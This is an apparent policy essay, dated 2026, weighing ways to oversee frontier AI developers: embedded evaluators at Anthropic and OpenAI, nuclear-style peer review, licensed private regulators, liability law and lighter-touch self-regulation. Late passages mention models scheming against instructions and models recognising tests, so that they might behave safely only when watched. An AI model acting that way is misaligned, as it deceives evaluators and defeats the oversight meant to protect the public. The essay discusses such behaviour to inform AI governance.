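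In early negotiations, the companies offered less than they had promised. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, cites two people who said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. One described talks about having company employees watch the evaluators as they worked. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies have secrets worth protecting, but to judge the danger, evaluators often need the information that rivals would most like to have.

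Ten days later, Anthropic announced better terms for METR, described in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees have office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public, but it can't veto METR's findings. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need the company's approval to publish.

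Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, was less independent. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, notes that Anthropic pays for the work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with a developer should serve as its embedded evaluator.

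OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI had dismissed three employees in October. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), an apparent repost of a CNBC article. OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them, and one of the dismissed men said his former colleagues were now afraid to. Boeing's engineers had similar worries about telling the FAA that they were under pressure.

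METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a review separate from the embedded scheme, shows how much a company can withhold. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR saw internal data, interviewed staff and could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, and said that publishing the details would help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His reason is a good one, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word, which is still better than relying only on Anthropic's.

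Six people also can't read everything, so embedded evaluators, like the FAA's auditors at Boeing, will have to choose carefully where to look. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, pointed out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate.

### A peer-review body like the nuclear industry's

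David Victor, a professor of public policy, wrote in the Los Angeles Times in September that embedded evaluators lacked the independence they needed. He preferred the model of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose advisory board he sits on. American reactor owners inspect one another's plants through INPO. Victor divides regulation into two jobs, learning about new risks and punishing firms that break rules. He thinks an industry body can do the first well because the industry has the best experts, and that reviewers who don't know what to look for can be worse than none.

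Such a body might have helped with the MAX, where FAA staff did not understand the system well enough to question it. Engineers from a rival developer would know which parts of a training run tend to go wrong and which reassuring test results mean little.

They would also learn their competitor's secrets. In 1979 most American electric utilities had their own territories, so one could teach another to run a reactor better without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and expect small technical leads to be very valuable. Victor accepts that few developers would lend their key employees to such a body, and suggests hiring well-paid permanent reviewers. This would reduce the problem, but the companies would still have to let the reviewers in.

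A bigger difficulty is that INPO depends on a strong regulator, insurers and shared liability for accidents. Victor says that firms in self-regulating industries fear disaster and stricter government rules. He thinks AI's biggest problem may be that the government can no longer credibly threaten to intervene. If he is right, an AI version of INPO could end up like Responsible Care, a chemical industry code without penalties.

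Congress could also copy the nuclear industry's shared liability. If every frontier developer had to contribute when one of them caused more damage than its insurance covered, rivals would have a financial reason to stop a reckless competitor. But the law that makes reactor owners share the cost also caps what they owe. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, note that capping liability does not limit the damage itself, but they still recommend offering AI developers a cap as an incentive to earn a safety certificate. A high cap might be worth accepting in exchange for real inspections, but a low one would leave the public to pay for the worst accidents.

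### Private evaluators competing under licence

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, develops Amodei's alternative to a government tester in more detail. It proposes that governments set the safety outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would withdraw the licence of any regulator that let companies miss the required outcomes.

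Private regulators would spare officials from having to design the tests themselves. Officials would need to recognise a bad result, which is often easier than knowing how to prevent one. Private regulators could also pay engineers more than a government agency can, and could fund new testing methods that no single developer would pay to create for everyone.

One objection is that AI evaluators might compete for the business of the developers they assess, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 crisis with the firms whose securities they rated. Competition could be even more damaging in frontier AI because there are so few customers. If there were six developers and an evaluator lost one for being strict, it would lose a large share of its market.

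In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han used a mathematical model to examine the incentives of private regulators. They warn against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Companies would learn to behave well around the most diligent regulators, who would then catch nobody, earn nothing and stop investing in better tests. They recommend paying regulators by default, but withholding payment if they turn out to have missed something they should have found. Their recommendation rests on theory rather than evidence, and it requires somebody to discover the misses, as the engineers who repeated the auditors' measurements did in Gujarat.

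Anthropic's framework warns of "evaluator shopping", in which developers look for the most lenient evaluator. It suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, and that the industry could pay them from a common fund. The Gujarat trial used both random assignment and central payment. But Anthropic offers them only as possibilities, and the example it gives of something to rate is the rigour of an evaluator's public reasoning. A persuasive report can still be wrong, so the government would also need to repeat some of the tests.

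If evaluators are assigned at random, developers can't choose them, so evaluators no longer compete for developers' business. They gain nothing by being lenient and have to satisfy the government instead. The licensing agency then needs enough expertise to tell good evaluations from bad ones, even though the scheme was meant to let it do without some of that expertise.

### Existing law and mandatory testing

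Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, thinks policymakers should start with the laws they already have. AI companies can be sued for selling defective products, acting negligently or harming people through unfair business practices, and several judges have let such cases past the initial stage. Executives can be personally liable for unlawful conduct. Khan wants federal and state officials to enforce these laws in response to the Hugging Face attack and similar breaches. She also asks Congress to consider mandatory testing of advanced systems, independent supervision and breaking up the largest companies.

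Her approach would avoid treating a new industry as if no law applied to it, as Congress nearly did with derivatives in 2000. It also makes voluntary standards more useful than they look. Kierans and colleagues explain that American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, even if the whole industry did less. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat at fault for having no working radio receiver, though most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could save. An AI developer could lose a case for ignoring a cheap precaution that its rivals also ignored.

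Liability works poorly for the very largest harms, however. Suppose a precaution costs $200 million and would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, but the company could pay at most $1 trillion before going bankrupt. (The figures are invented.)

| Who would bear the loss | Loss if the accident happens | Average loss avoided by the precaution | Is the precaution worth $200 million? |
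|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | $5 trillion | $500 million | Yes |
| The company | $1 trillion | $100 million | No |

Limited liability created the same problem at the banks, and a stricter law doesn't solve it if the company can't pay.

Lawsuits can also discourage a company from testing for dangers, since a test that reveals one becomes evidence for the next plaintiff. Kierans and colleagues expect the opposite, because good records help a responsible developer show that it took care. Both effects probably exist, with lawsuits encouraging careful firms to test and discouraging careless ones. Khan's proposal for mandatory testing would help, because a developer could no longer protect itself by not running the test. She did not say who should do the testing, which is the main focus of the other proposals.

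Her approach and Amodei's overlap more than her criticism of him suggests. According to InfoCom, he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the new safety rules.

### The case for a lighter touch

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, called Amodei's idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that Sacks argued models would queue for approval while China, without that constraint, caught up. Queues are a serious concern, since certifying the MAX took five years and an AI model that waited that long would be worthless. Reviews under the government's voluntary scheme take no more than 30 days, so a queue isn't inevitable, but a shorter review will also miss more.

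Kahn replies that restaurants and carmakers compete well enough under safety rules, and that some of China's AI laws are already stricter than America's. His answer on China is only partly convincing, because the laws he mentions cover data labelling and marking AI-generated content, and do little to slow down a powerful model.

Sacks also accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, by which he means frightening the government into rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. Amodei answered that his company tries to exempt smaller rivals. Anthropic's framework applies only to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. However, this exemption means a small company could build a dangerous model without any of the proposed tests.

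Incumbents do appear to influence the rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. Legislators may simply have been cautious, since it is easier to require what companies already do. Either way, the pattern gives little support to Sacks's fear that large developers are getting harsh rules passed to crush their competitors.

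Altman has argued for a "lighter touch" because the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI*. People accept some harm from cars and medicines for the same reason, and a rule that prevented every harm would prevent most progress. The argument is much weaker for irreversible catastrophes. It also leaves open who decides which bad things are acceptable, which matters because the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit.

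Aram Gavoor, a law professor whose work City Journal summarises, offers the most developed defence of self-regulation. He argues that legislation moves slowly, political coalitions break up and technical definitions go out of date, so regulators alternate between doing too little and doing too much. Recent Supreme Court decisions have also weakened federal agencies. He thinks companies have a selfish reason to regulate themselves well, because doing so reduces the threat of government intervention.

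This approach depends on a credible threat of government intervention, which Victor believes the American government can no longer make. It also gives companies a reason to do just enough to keep the government away. In arguing for the scheme, City Journal describes its benefit to industry as close to a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

City Journal suggests a stronger version, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers under the SEC. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI research, had also sketched a scheme with a financial model in July. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the business, so it has far more power than the White House accord gives anyone. But it needs the SEC behind it, and it makes mistakes of its own. A review that its board commissioned in 2009 found that it had received credible warnings about Allen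 Stanford's fraudulent investments years before they collapsed, and had not properly investigated. (The SEC missed the fraud for years as well.)

### Regret over social media

Legislators have used regret about an earlier industry to argue for acting on AI before a disaster. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had questioned Dickson about the MAX in 2020, opened a May 2023 hearing on AI by saying that Congress "failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had an obligation to act on AI before the threats became real. At the same hearing, Altman recommended a new agency to license the most capable models, but in 2026 he asked for much lighter regulation. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system run by an independent body, but Congress did not enact it.

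Blumenthal admitted that Congress failed to act on social media. Congress had no elaborate system for supervising it, so we can't learn from its regret which kind of oversight works. His statement does suggest that waiting for complete evidence has a downside, because companies and their users come to depend on a product before anyone has measured the harm.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, began setting up its own oversight schemes around 2018, and Khan thinks they served mainly to hold off the government. Jury trials later revealed that the company had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. If this reading is right, the courts uncovered evidence that self-regulation had not, which supports her case for relying on existing law.

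Congress may limit the states, which have done most of the legislating on AI so far. A bipartisan draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). Supporters of such a pause want one national rule instead of many, but a legislator who regrets leaving social media unregulated would want a strong federal law before giving up the state ones.

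### Where the comparisons with older industries fail

Engineers broadly agree on how to test an aircraft wing, but there is no settled way to test a frontier model. Britain's AI Security Institute said that many tests for scheming, where a model secretly works against its instructions, relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions (Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes the dispute). The US government ran into the problem in June 2026, when the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 because users could get round its safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious this was and said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

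There is no agreed standard for testing the models, which is a reason to let companies help design the tests, since they know the models best. Letting them judge the results is hard to justify, because without a standard, a developer can choose a test that its model passes.

AI also lacks a long accident record like aviation's. A developer may replace a frontier model before rare failures have had time to appear, and the old model's record is weak evidence of how its successor will behave. This lack of data weakens the case for relying on companies to regulate themselves, since bankers had far more data before 2008 and still misjudged the risk.

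AI is changing so quickly that a law specifying particular tests might be out of date before it took effect. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also found, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR assessment from November, that some of the most important capabilities were getting harder to measure, so it makes sense to leave the detailed methods to people who work on the models every day. But Boeing made its most dangerous change to MCAS after the FAA had formed its view of the system. When developers keep modifying their models, outsiders have many more chances to rely on an outdated assessment. An evaluator therefore needs continuing access, and a developer shouldn't be the only one to decide which changes are worth reporting.

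Unlike aircraft, some AI models can tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to judge whether conversations came from tests or from real use. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. A model that can tell the difference might behave safely only during tests.

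The nearest precedent for an AI model that might behave better when tested is Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Independent researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road. The equivalent evidence for AI is records of how models behave during training and ordinary use, and companies hold most of these. Regulators therefore need the companies' cooperation more than they would if a laboratory test were enough. They also have less reason to accept a company's word that its model passed, since even an honest developer could be mistaken.

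Public agencies have few people who can oversee frontier AI, and AI companies pay far more. This is the best practical argument for relying on private experts, at least until governments can train or hire enough of their own. But if the arrangement becomes permanent, agency staff may lose the practice they need to supervise those experts, as happened at the FAA.

Private evaluators are scarce too. METR helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, works inside Anthropic and is one of OpenAI's four assessors. If it consistently misses a certain kind of fault, both companies could release models that have it. Some of the rules the companies discussed in October would stop an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but make the shortage of experts worse. Licensing more evaluators would help only as fast as people can learn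 the job, so for now a government that wants independent testing will have to pay to train some testers itself.
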